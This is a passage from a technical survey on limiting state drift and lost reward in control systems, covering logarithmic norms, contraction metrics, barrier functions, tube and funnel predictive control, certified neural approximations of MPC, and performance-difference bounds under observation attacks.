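In continuous time, Grönwall's inequality gives a lasting bound on drift only if the rate is negative, and the logarithmic norm can provide such a rate. Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in his 1958 thesis to bound the errors of numerical methods for differential equations, as Söderlind recounts in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory* (2006).

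For a linear system ds/dt = A·s, *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) gives the definition as

μ(A) = lim (‖I + h·A‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Over a very short time h, the system multiplies distances by at most about 1 + h·μ(A). The ordinary norm ‖A‖ measures the size of A and discards its sign. The logarithmic norm adds A to the identity first, so a system that pulls states together gets a negative value. For ds/dt = −s, ‖A‖ is 1 and μ(A) is −1. The bound from the logarithmic norm,

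‖s(t) − ŝ(t)‖ ≤ e^(μ(A)·t)·‖s₀ − ŝ₀‖,

then gives e^(−t), which is exact, instead of the e^t from the Lipschitz constant. No smaller constant than μ(A) makes this inequality true for all starting states and all times.

The logarithmic norm also lets us analyse the dynamics and the policy separately without losing the sign of the feedback, because μ(A + B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B). For example, if the dynamics are ds/dt = 0.2·s + a and the policy is a = −0.3·s, the Lipschitz constants add up to β = 0.5, whereas the logarithmic norms add up to the true rate, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If action errors are at most 0.01, Grönwall's inequality with β = −0.1 then limits the drift to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for all time.

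For the Euclidean distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. Other ways of measuring distance give other values. For one 6-by-6 matrix in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?*, the rate is −3 if distance means the largest absolute difference in any coordinate, −4.24 for Euclidean distance, and −4.5 for the sum of the absolute differences. The true long-run rate is −4.55. A poor choice of distance can make the rate positive for a stable system, which is why contraction theory lets the measure of distance vary.

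### Contraction

Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced contraction analysis for nonlinear systems in the 1990s. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) describes its main results. The method follows a tiny displacement δs from one trajectory to its neighbour instead of comparing two distant trajectories directly. If the closed loop without errors is ds/dt = F(s), the displacement changes at the rate J·δs, where J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives.

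A metric M(s) assigns this displacement the squared length δsᵀ·M(s)·δs. M is a positive definite matrix, so every nonzero displacement has a positive length, and it may differ from state to state. The system is contracting at rate α > 0 if, in every state,

dM/dt + M·J + Jᵀ·M ≤ −2α·M.

Here dM/dt is the rate of change of M along the trajectory, and "≤" means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The left side gives the rate of change of squared lengths measured by M, so lengths shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt). If M is the identity everywhere, the condition requires the logarithmic norm of J to be at most −α in every state.

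To get a drift limit, draw a curve from the unperturbed state to the perturbed one and measure its length ℓ with the metric. Each small piece of the curve shrinks at rate α or faster. A disturbance of size D, added to the perturbed system's rate of change, lengthens the curve at a rate of at most √m₂·D, where m₂ is the largest eigenvalue that M has anywhere. So

dℓ/dt ≤ −α·ℓ + √m₂·D,

and ℓ never exceeds √m₂·D/α if the two trajectories start together. The ordinary distance is at most ℓ/√m₁, where m₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. This gives

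drift ≤ (D/α)·√(m₂/m₁).

If action errors are at most ε, D is L_a·ε. With D = 0.01, a rate α of 0.5 and an eigenvalue ratio of 25, the drift stays below 0.1. In discrete time, the bound has 1 − ρ in place of α, where each step multiplies lengths by ρ.

The ratio m₂/m₁ measures how much the metric distorts distance. A metric that weights one direction far more heavily than another may give a faster contraction rate, but the distortion increases the drift limit when the result is converted into ordinary distance. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a method that searches for the metric with the smallest drift limit instead of the fastest rate.

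One of their examples shows why ordinary distance may not be good enough:

ds₁/dt = −s₁ + s₁·s₂ and ds₂/dt = −s₁² − s₂.

Every trajectory's distance from the origin shrinks exactly as e^(−t), so a one-line Lyapunov argument proves stability. However, the system is not contracting in Euclidean distance, because two trajectories can move apart even while both approach the origin. If one trajectory starts at (0, 5) and another starts slightly displaced in s₁, the displacement changes at the rate (s₂ − 1)·δs₁. It grows until s₂ has fallen to 1, by which time it is about 11 times its original size.

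Conversely, Tsukamoto and colleagues show that every system whose trajectories converge exponentially to each other has a contraction metric. Finding one is difficult because most nonlinear systems have no formula for it. For some robots, a candidate is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard it is to accelerate each joint in the current posture.

### Large transients in stable systems

Even a correct proof of stability allows the drift to grow a great deal before it shrinks. Suppose the difference between two trajectories has two coordinates, d₁ and d₂, and each step multiplies it by the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9):

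d₁' = 0.9·d₁ + 10·d₂ and d₂' = 0.9·d₂.

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, the same factor as in the harmless one-dimensional system, so every difference eventually decays to zero. But each step also adds ten times d₂ to d₁. After n steps, a unit error in d₂ produces a drift of 10·n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹ in d₁.

| Step | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
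| 20 | 27.0 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 0.015 |
| 63 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

The drift peaks at about 38.7 and does not fall back below 1 until step 63. In a ten-step episode, it would only grow.

Persistent errors cause more drift. If d₂ receives an error of 0.01 at every step, it settles at 0.1, as in the one-dimensional system. That constant 0.1 adds 1 to d₁ per step, so d₁ settles at 10. This drift is a hundred times larger than in the one-dimensional system, even though the action bound and the eigenvalues are the same.

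The stability conditions reflect this through their constants. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, weighting the coordinates gives a bound that levels off. If a unit of d₂ counts as 100 units of distance, each step shrinks every difference by a factor of at most 0.951. The square root of m₂/m₁ is then 100, and the drift limit is 100·0.01/(1 − 0.951), or about 20.6, roughly twice the true value of 10. Someone who reads only the rate of 0.951 would expect a mild system, because the size of the transient appears only in the factor of 100.

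In *Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects*, Reuter (2019) discusses this growth as a known property of non-normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are not all at right angles to each other. In normal matrices, each independent direction evolves without affecting the others, so an error always shrinks if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude. Mechanical systems often have the one-way coupling that causes transient growth, because a velocity error keeps adding to the position error until the velocity error fades.

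In continuous time, the logarithmic norm gives the fastest rate at which a difference can initially grow, while the eigenvalues determine its long-run growth or decay. Suppose ds/dt = A·s, where A has rows (−0.1, 10) and (0, −0.1). Both eigenvalues are −0.1, so differences eventually decay at a rate of about 0.1. But the Euclidean logarithmic norm is 4.9, so some differences initially grow at that rate.

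### Barrier functions and input-to-state safety

Many applications do not require the robot to stay near one trajectory, as long as it stays out of a forbidden region. A barrier function h encodes this. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The policy is safe if, in every state,

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

for some constant γ > 0. The state may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it does so and can never cross.

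Input-to-state safety extends this guarantee to imperfect actions. Suppose an action error of at most ε can lower dh/dt by at most cε, so that dh/dt ≥ −γ·h − cε. Writing v = −h turns this into dv/dt ≤ −γ·v + cε. Grönwall's inequality then gives

v(t) ≤ v(0)·e^(−γt) + (cε/γ)·(1 − e^(−γt)).

If the episode starts inside the safe region, v(0) is at most zero, so h never falls below −cε/γ. The state is therefore guaranteed to stay within a slightly larger region, and the added margin can be computed in advance. In discrete time, the condition h' ≥ ρ·h − cε likewise gives a margin of cε/(1 − ρ).

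Suppose a robot sets its own speed and has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall. If p is its distance from the wall in metres, then h = p − 1, and the policy never approaches the wall faster than γ·(p − 1). If γ is 0.5 per second and the speed can be off by 0.1 metres per second, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 metres, so the robot may come as close as 0.8 metres but no closer. A designer who needs the full metre can place the barrier at 1.2 metres.

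A larger γ makes the margin smaller, but it also lets the robot approach the wall faster, so it has to brake harder near the edge. The policy also has to satisfy its condition in the extra 0.2-metre strip, where the robot may behave unpredictably if it was trained never to enter it.

The barrier does not constrain motion along the wall. Small errors in that direction can add up without limit while h stays positive, so a system can be input-to-state safe and still have unbounded drift. For collision avoidance, this makes input-to-state safety easier to achieve than incremental stability, but achieving it does not show that the robot will reach its goal.

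### Learned certificates

Researchers can seldom write down a Lyapunov function or contraction metric for a neural network policy. One older approach uses convex optimization to search for a polynomial function. According to Tsukamoto and colleagues, this works for polynomial or rational dynamics, but the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many researchers therefore train a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function or contraction metric.

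Training penalizes such a network wherever it violates the stability condition g(s) = V(s') − ρ·V(s) ≤ 0. Low training error shows that g is negative at the sampled states, but it could still be positive between them. If g has Lipschitz constant L and is at most −η at a sampled state, it cannot be positive within η/L of that state. If such neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the condition holds throughout.

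*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) addresses incremental input-to-state stability, the condition that directly bounds drift, for discrete-time systems with unknown dynamics. It relies on the theorem that a system has this property if it has a Lyapunov function that compares two trajectories. Its definition of a system also assumes that no trajectory leaves the state space under study. For a real robot, this assumption has to be established separately, because the guarantee no longer holds if a single action error carries the state outside that space.

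Covering a region with samples quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and two-trajectory functions double that number because they take a pair of states as input. A pole on a cart has four state variables, so a pair of states has eight. A grid with 100 points per variable needs 10¹⁶ points, before counting the possible action errors. A contraction metric that does not change with time depends on only one state, which reduces the grid to 10⁸ points, although each check involves a matrix.

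Verification also becomes harder for small drifts. As two states approach each other, the amount by which a Lyapunov function can fall in one step shrinks towards zero, eventually dropping below any fixed margin η. A grid of fixed spacing can therefore prove that large drifts shrink, but it leaves a band of nearby pairs of states uncovered, and the drift limit cannot be smaller than that band. Finer grids narrow the band but require much more computation.

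Learned contraction metrics avoid part of the problem by tolerating errors. Tsukamoto and colleagues' neural contraction metric is a network trained to reproduce good metrics that an optimizer has computed for many sampled states. The robot uses the network instead of solving an optimization problem at every moment. The analysis treats the network's error as one more disturbance, so the drift limit grows in proportion to that error. The limit is proven only if there is a valid bound on the error over the whole region, including the states between the samples.

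Another approach encloses all the states that the closed loop can reach, without using a certificate function. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) does this with boxes. A network verifier bounds the policy's actions over each box, and an embedding system moves the box forward in time by tracking its lower and upper corners together.

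The growth of a box enclosing the system's possible states provably depends on how fast the closed loop expands there, how wide the box was at the start, and how loosely the verifier bounds the network. One algorithm estimates the expansion during each control step and splits any box that is about to become too wide. On one benchmark, its enclosure was 33% more accurate than that of the best existing splitting method and took a quarter of the time to compute.

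Splitting helps because a box is usually a poor fit for the true set of reachable states. Each new box must cover every state reachable from the previous box, including from corners that no trajectory can reach, so the excess accumulates. The computed boxes can therefore expand even when the true trajectories converge, and a verification failure caused by this expansion does not show that the policy is unstable.

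## Tubes and funnels as designs with a known drift limit

The stability conditions in the previous section test an existing closed loop. Engineers can also design a system to limit drift from the start. They decide how large an action error the system has to withstand, calculate how far that error can push the state, and leave that much room in every plan. This gives a tube, a set around the planned trajectory that the true state provably never leaves. A bound on each action error then limits drift over the whole episode, but the plans become more cautious and the computation can be heavy.

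### Planning with a margin

Model predictive control uses a model of the dynamics to find the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, subject to limits on the states and actions. It carries out only the first action, measures the new state and solves the problem again from there.

An ordinary plan may run right along a limit, where the smallest disturbance breaks it. Tube-based predictive control, which David Mayne and colleagues set out for linear systems in 2005, keeps a calculated distance from the limits. Take the system

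s' = 1.2·s + a + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where w is an unknown disturbance and neither the state nor the action may exceed 1 in size. Without control, the state grows by a fifth at every step.

The planner first ignores w and computes a nominal plan, which consists of planned states z and planned actions v with z' = 1.2·z + v. The controller then adds feedback on the error e = s − z by applying a = v − 0.7·e. Subtracting the plan from the real system gives

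e' = 1.2·e − 0.7·e + w = 0.5·e + w.

If e is at most 0.2 in size, the next error is at most 0.5·0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is therefore a robust invariant set, which means that an error that starts inside it stays inside for any values of w within its bound. A smaller interval around zero would not work, because a constant w of 0.1 drives the error towards 0.2.

The last step is to tighten the constraints. The real state can be up to 0.2 away from the plan, so the planner keeps z within 0.8. The feedback can add up to 0.7·0.2 = 0.14 to the action, so the planner keeps v within 0.86. Any plan that respects these tighter limits keeps the real system within the original ones.

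The feedback makes the tube narrow enough to be useful. Without it, the error follows e' = 1.2·e + w and can reach 0.99 after six steps and 1.29 after seven, so no plan longer than six steps fits within the state limit. A gain of −0.3 is too weak, because the error then shrinks by only a tenth per step and the tube extends 1 unit to each side, filling the whole permitted range.

If the controller follows one plan for the whole episode, the undisturbed system follows that plan exactly, so e equals the state drift. A controller that replans from the measured state may choose different plans in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Both runs stay within the limits, but their states can differ by more than 0.2.

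Replanning can also leave the controller in a state from which no acceptable plan exists. The usual remedy is to make every plan end in a terminal set, a region where some permitted action always keeps the planned state inside. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one such action at the end. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove that their controller always has a plan if it has one at the start.

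### A certified action error as the disturbance

Now suppose that w comes entirely from the policy, with no outside disturbance. If a per-step certificate limits the action deviation to U, the deviation shifts the next state by at most L_a·U, where L_a is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the action. In the example L_a is 1, so a certificate with U = 0.1 fits the tube we already calculated. The planner only has to tighten its action limit a little more, to 1 − 0.14 − 0.1 = 0.76, because the deviation itself uses up part of the limit.

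In the tube calculation, the certificate accounts for the new error at each step, and the factor 0.5 accounts for the displaced state, which the certificate leaves out. The certificate has to hold only for states the system can reach inside the tube.

The design works only up to a certain size of error. No room is left for planned actions once U reaches about 0.42, or for planned states once it reaches 0.5.

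### Funnels around a manoeuvre

A plane that rolls sharply between two trees may be far more sensitive to errors at some moments than at others. A tube of constant width would have to be wide enough for the most sensitive moment. A funnel is a tube whose size and shape change over time.

Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, describe a funnel with a Lyapunov function V(t, d), where d is the deviation from the planned state at time t, and a threshold ρ(t). The funnel at time t contains every deviation with V(t, d) ≤ ρ(t). It is valid if, for every allowed disturbance,

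dV/dt < dρ/dt whenever V(t, d) = ρ(t).

The state would have to cross the funnel's boundary to leave, but at the boundary V always rises more slowly than the threshold, so the state stays inside. Unlike a stability proof, this condition doesn't require V to fall.

For example, suppose the deviation follows dd/dt = k·d + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and the funnel extends a distance r(t) to each side of the plan. The condition becomes dr/dt > k·r + 0.1. If k is −0.5, the feedback corrects errors, and a funnel with r = 0.4 may narrow at any rate below 0.1 per unit of time. If k is +0.5 during a violent part of the manoeuvre, the same funnel must widen at a rate above 0.3. A funnel can be valid even while the loop amplifies errors, if this phase is short enough for the funnel to stay reasonably narrow.

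### Computing funnels with sums of squares

The boundary contains infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one by one. If V, ρ and the dynamics are polynomials, the condition requires that a certain polynomial is never negative. This is hard to decide in general, but a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimization, can search for such decompositions efficiently.

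To apply the test only on the boundary, the program looks for an extra polynomial L such that

dρ/dt − dV/dt − L·(V − ρ)

is a sum of squares. On the boundary V equals ρ, so the term with L disappears and dρ/dt − dV/dt cannot be negative there. Because L multiplies V, the program cannot optimize both at once. It holds one fixed while improving the other and then swaps them, reducing the funnel's volume as it goes. The result may be larger than necessary, and if the search fails, a valid funnel may still exist.

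Small funnels suit obstacle avoidance because they fit through gaps, but a large funnel is better for reaching a goal from as many starting states as possible. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake, 2012) designs controllers that maximize the size of the funnel leading to a goal, and tests them on a real double pendulum with a very weak motor.

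Practical calculations often weaken the proof by replacing the true dynamics with a polynomial that is accurate near the planned trajectory, and by checking the condition only at selected times. Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010), in *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, compared exact and time-sampled checks on a satellite model with six state variables and reported that sampling can give almost identical funnels in much less time. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, tested funnels for a simple wheeled vehicle against its true dynamics and found no violation at 39,000 boundary points per funnel. Such a test can reveal a bad approximation, but it doesn't prove that the condition holds between the tested points.

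### Linking funnels and flying through them

A robot can carry out one funnel after another if the outlet of the first lies entirely inside the inlet of the second. The two then form a single longer funnel. Jaffar constrains the inlet and outlet in the optimization so that funnels fit together whenever their planned trajectories meet.

A plane's dynamics are the same at every position and compass heading, so Majumdar and Tedrake can shift a stored funnel to wherever the plane is. Only the other state variables, such as speed and tilt, then have to fit the next funnel's inlet. Position errors carry over from one manoeuvre to the next, so the plane can eventually drift far from its undisturbed route, but the planner checks each new funnel against the obstacles from the plane's actual position.

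Majumdar and Tedrake tested this on a 77-gram model plane, described by 12 state variables and flying at about 19 km/h. They first computed a funnel for a single left-hand manoeuvre and flew it 30 times from different starting states, and the plane stayed inside the funnel every time. The calculation assumed no wind or modelling error, so the flights mainly show that their model of the plane was accurate. With only 30 flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of leaving the funnel is still almost 10%.

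They then built a library of 40 manoeuvres and set up 15 obstacle courses with poles and a hoop. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch. About 35% of the gaps between neighbouring obstacles were narrower than the plane's 44-centimetre wingspan. The plane cleared 14 courses and clipped a pole on the other. On that course, the planner had chosen an aggressive manoeuvre that required more from the control surfaces than they could deliver. The funnel's guarantee did not apply because it holds only when the control surfaces stay within their limits.

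Majumdar and Tedrake also derived conditions on the size and spacing of obstacles under which a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) always has a collision-free funnel available. The quadrotor's funnels allow for a crosswind that changes its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s².

### Networks that imitate a predictive controller

Solving an optimization problem at every step can be too slow for a fast robot or a cheap processor. A neural network can learn to imitate the predictive controller and compute actions much faster, but it makes small action errors. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) chose the permitted error before training. They designed a predictive controller that tolerates any action error up to that size, then trained a network to stay within it.

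If the network's error stays within the limit in every state the system visits, the system stays within its state constraints and converges to a robust invariant set around the target. It also never leaves the region where the controller has a valid plan. An error bound that covers this region therefore holds for the entire episode, and the system cannot drift into unfamiliar states where the error exceeds it.

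Hertneck and colleagues' example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, which the controller had to hold at an unstable operating point. The controller tolerated errors of up to 0.0051 in the coolant flow, which can vary between 0 and 2. The proof behind the design assumes a feedback law that makes nearby trajectories approach each other, so the tube widens along the plan but levels off. By their formula, the end of the 180-step plan has to stay within about 73% of the original state limits. An earlier design based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same problem, which no network could achieve.

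They ran the network from 34,980 random starting states and counted a run as a success only if the error stayed within the limit at every step. The success rate was 99.87%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one, gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points for a sample of this size. So, with 99% confidence, at least 99% of random starts have the guarantee. The network controlled the reactor during these runs, so the test measured its error in the states that its own actions led to. But the result doesn't guarantee that any particular starting state will succeed, and an adversary could pick one that fails.

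### Proving the error bound everywhere

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, replace the statistical check with a worst-case argument. Suppose every state is within a distance δ of some training state. At the training state, the network and the controller differ by at most a known amount ε_D. Moving from there to the actual state changes the controller's action by at most L_C·δ and the network's by at most L_N·δ, where L_C and L_N are their Lipschitz constants. The action error is therefore at most

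ε_D + (L_C + L_N)·δ

in every state, and a designer can choose δ to meet the required limit.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, apply this to a simulated reactor with four state variables. They set the tolerated error at 0.05, which is 10% of the action range, and aimed for an error of at most 0.01 at the training states. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 and 3.5, these limits require δ = 0.006 and 6,417,883 training states. The trained network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, compared with 20.7 milliseconds for the original controller, and never broke a constraint in 100 simulated runs.

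The proof depends on conditions that are hard to confirm. The network's Lipschitz constant follows from its weights, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the controller's constant from 10,000 sampled states, and it could be higher elsewhere. The nearby training state also has to lie in the same region where the controller's action changes smoothly, and spacing the training states closely does not ensure this on its own.

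The table compares three of these designs. The error each one tolerates depends on the system and the length of the plan, so a design that tolerates a larger error is not necessarily better.

| Design | State variables | Steps planned ahead | Tolerated action error | Share of action range | Training states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues, reactor | 2 | 180 | 0.0051 | 0.26% | 1.6 million |
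| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone moving vertically | 2 | 30 | 3 newtons | 5% | 1.2 million |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, reactor | 4 | 10 | 0.05 mol/L | 10% | 6.4 million |

In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) approximate the controller with kernel interpolation instead of a neural network. This method computes an action from stored solutions at nearby states. Their algorithm divides the state space into smaller and smaller boxes until a formula puts the error below the limit in each one. The formula needs a bound on how complex the controller's behaviour is. They extrapolate this bound from samples with a heuristic, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that extrapolation.

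### What the margin costs

A design has to leave room for the proven bound on the error, which may be far larger than the errors that occur. In Alsmeier and colleagues' reactor, the largest error in 16,000 decisions was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the 0.05 that the controller allows for, so the plans stay further from the limits than this network's actual errors require.

The margin grows quickly if the tube calculation leaves out the feedback, as it does here. The drone's dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1.05, so the possible error grows with every step of the plan. By the last tightened step of a 30-step plan, the margin removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. For the reactor, the same formula gives a loss of about a quarter after nine steps. A longer plan would leave even less room. Including error feedback in the calculation could stop this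 growth, but only if the feedback makes errors shrink.

If the tube becomes too wide, no planned state satisfies the tightened limits and the controller cannot produce a plan. Liu and colleagues warn of this for their probabilistic tubes and suggest first building a feedback term into the action, so that the Lipschitz constant describes a system that amplifies errors less. Castellano and colleagues look up stored solutions, which is between 100 and 1,000 times faster than computing new ones with a predictive controller. They have to assume that the shrunken problem has a solution from every permitted state, including states at the edge, from which the system must get back inside the tighter limits in one step.

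Computation limits the number of state variables, as it does for learned certificates. If training states were spaced as they were for the four-variable reactor, a similar system with eight variables would need around 40 trillion of them. For a two-variable reactor, Hertneck and colleagues' entire procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, although they note that parallel computing could shorten this. Tokmak and colleagues needed 9 hours for the same two-variable reactor.

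Funnels scale better to more variables because each covers only the region around one trajectory. Majumdar and Tedrake took about an hour to compute the plane's first funnel and 20 to 25 minutes for each quadrotor funnel. Both vehicles were modelled with 12 state variables. Jaffar finds that most of the time now goes into constructing the semidefinite program rather than solving it. But a funnel library covers only manoeuvres chosen in advance, and a change in the dynamics requires new funnels.

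### Checking action chunks with a backup plan

For a large robot policy that acts on camera images, covering every possible input with samples is impractical. Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and check its proposed actions just before the robot executes them. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) do this in *Certify, Then Select* for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into chunks of several actions. Their method, CAST, draws a few chunks, usually eight, and discards those that fail a safety check. It then executes the remaining chunk that a separately trained network rates most likely to complete the task.

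The check predicts the robot's path during the chunk and a backup manoeuvre after it, in which the robot brakes or holds its position. At every step of both, the predicted distance from the hazard must exceed a margin for errors in the robot's predicted position and in the forecast of the hazard. The check also limits how fast the robot may approach the hazard during the chunk. The backup gives the robot something safe to do if no later chunk passes, which is similar to the purpose of the terminal set in predictive control.

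Moroncelli and Roveda prove that executing a chunk that passed the check never breaks the constraint, as long as the prediction errors stay within their margins. Each prediction starts from the robot's current state, so the margin has to cover only the drift within one chunk and its backup. They show how to set the hazard margin from recorded episodes so that it holds for a whole episode with a chosen probability. They do not set the margin for the robot's own prediction error this way, so the guarantee still needs a drift limit from another source.

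In a simulation where an arm moves a can past a moving obstacle, the original policy completed the task without breaking the constraint in 34% of episodes. A conventional safety filter, which changes each action just enough to satisfy the constraint, raised this to 61%. CAST reached 89%, and most of its improvement over the filter came from ranking the chunks by expected success.

Even a chunk with a valid backup can lead to a dead end. In another simulation, a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes that a wheeled robot had learned. Some chunks that led towards the zone passed the check, but once the robot was in front of the zone, the policy rarely proposed a safe way to continue. The robot could stop safely, but it didn't reach the goal.

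Moroncelli and Roveda therefore added an estimate of whether the policy will keep finding safe chunks. For each candidate, the program simulates several continuations and counts how many have a safe chunk at each of the next eight decisions or reach the goal first. This raised the success rate from 81% to 99%. The method works only if the policy has some chance of producing a way out. Otherwise, drawing more samples doesn't help, and the robot needs an action from outside the policy to continue.

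## Bounds on lost reward from changes in the action distribution

Most of the guarantees so far bound state drift and require some knowledge of the dynamics. The value loss can also be bounded directly from how much a perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities. These bounds hold for any dynamics, even chaotic ones. But they allow for a single wrong action ruining the rest of the episode, so in long episodes they are useful only when the probabilities change very little.

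### An adversary that changes only what the agent sees

Zhang and colleagues model faulty observations with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set B(s) for every state s, containing the observations that an adversary may show the agent instead of s. The adversary is a fixed function ν that picks one observation, ν(s), from this set. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), the distribution that its policy assigns to the false observation, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state.

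Because the adversary ν is fixed, it and the policy form a single policy, π_ν, which follows π(·|ν(s)) in state s. Comparing an attacked agent with an undisturbed one therefore means comparing two policies in the same environment. Finding the most harmful adversary for a given policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

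Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states and two actions. One action in each state earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. Without the adversary, the best policy has a value of 100. But the right action in the first state is wrong in the other two, so the adversary can always show a state that triggers the wrong action, and this policy then earns nothing. An agent that picks actions at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the state it is shown. With the adversary, no policy in this example is best from every starting state.

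### The performance difference lemma

Sham Kakade and John Langford proved the main tool for comparing two policies in 2002. Write V(s) for the expected total reward of the unperturbed policy π from state s, and Q(s, a) for its expected total reward if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is negative for a bad action, and it includes all the later consequences of that action. If J is a policy's expected total reward from the start of an episode, the lemma says that

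J(π_ν) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γ·A(s₁, a₁) + γ²·A(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the states and actions come from a run of the perturbed policy.

To prove it, we write each advantage as the expected value of r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t. When we multiply by γ^t and add up the steps, the V terms from consecutive steps cancel, leaving the perturbed run's total discounted reward minus V(s₀).

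The two-step example from the first section shows how this works. Its dynamics were s' = s + a, its policy a = s and its reward s + a, and readings that were 0.5 too low cut the total reward from 6 to 4. At the first step, the agent in state 1 takes action 0.5 instead of 1. If it made no further errors, it would collect 4.5 instead of 6, so the advantage is −1.5. At the second step, it is in state 1.5 and takes action 1 instead of 1.5, so the advantage is −0.5. The two advantages add up to −2, which equals the change in value.

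Like a per-step certificate, the lemma compares only actions taken in the same state. The displaced state affects the result through the advantage and through the states that the perturbed agent visits. To turn the lemma into a bound, we have to limit at least one of these two.

### Coupling two runs

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If two agents choose between left and right, and the undisturbed one turns left with probability 0.7 and the attacked one with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.1. We can simulate both agents with one random number between 0 and 1, so that the first turns left if the number is below 0.7 and the second if it is below 0.6. Each agent keeps its own probabilities, but their choices differ only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens a tenth of the time. Simulating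 two distributions together like this is called a coupling. For any two distributions with total variation distance η, there is a coupling in which the two choices agree with probability 1 − η.

We can run the undisturbed and perturbed agents side by side from the same starting state, using the same random numbers for the actions and for the environment. Their states remain identical as long as they choose the same actions. If they have agreed so far, they disagree at the next step with probability at most η. The probability that they agree for all t steps is therefore at least (1 − η)^t, which is at least 1 − tη, so the distributions of their states after t steps differ by at most tη in total variation.

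If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step t also differs by at most tη. Over T steps this adds up to

η·(1 + 2 + … + T) = η·T(T + 1)/2,

so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. For η = 0.001, it allows a loss of about 5 out of 100 in a hundred-step episode and about 500 out of 1,000 in a thousand-step one. Keeping (1 − η)^t instead of the simpler 1 − tη lowers these figures to 4.9 and 368.

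The loss is this large in some environments. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and earns 1 per step. The undisturbed robot never steps off, but the perturbed one does so with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing after it falls. Its expected loss over 1,000 steps is about 368. If someone put the robot back on the ledge after each fall, each fall would lose only one step's reward, and the expected loss would be 1.

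The probability that the two runs have separated is at most tη. This does not limit the state drift, because runs that have separated could be a millimetre or a kilometre apart.

### The quadratic bound in imitation learning

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a similar result for imitation in 2010. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and that in the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Over T steps, the learner's expected total reward is at most T²ε below the expert's, because the chance of any disagreement during the episode is at most Tε, and an episode with a disagreement loses at most T in reward.

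This bound holds however badly the learner behaves in unfamiliar states. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it reaches only states that the expert would also have reached. The proof assumes the maximum possible loss for every step after that.

Simchowitz and colleagues show more generally that if the learner's remaining cost never exceeds B, whatever action it takes next, the excess cost is at most B·Tε. Setting B = T gives Ross and Bagnell's bound. If the learner can always recover at a total cost of 5, the bound is 5Tε, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

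### Zhang and colleagues' theorem

Theorem 5 in Zhang and colleagues' paper applies this reasoning to observation errors and discounted rewards. Let R_max be the largest size of any single reward. Let η be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all observations ŝ that the adversary may show there. Then, from every starting state, even the most harmful adversary causes a value loss of at most

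α·η, with α = 2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max.

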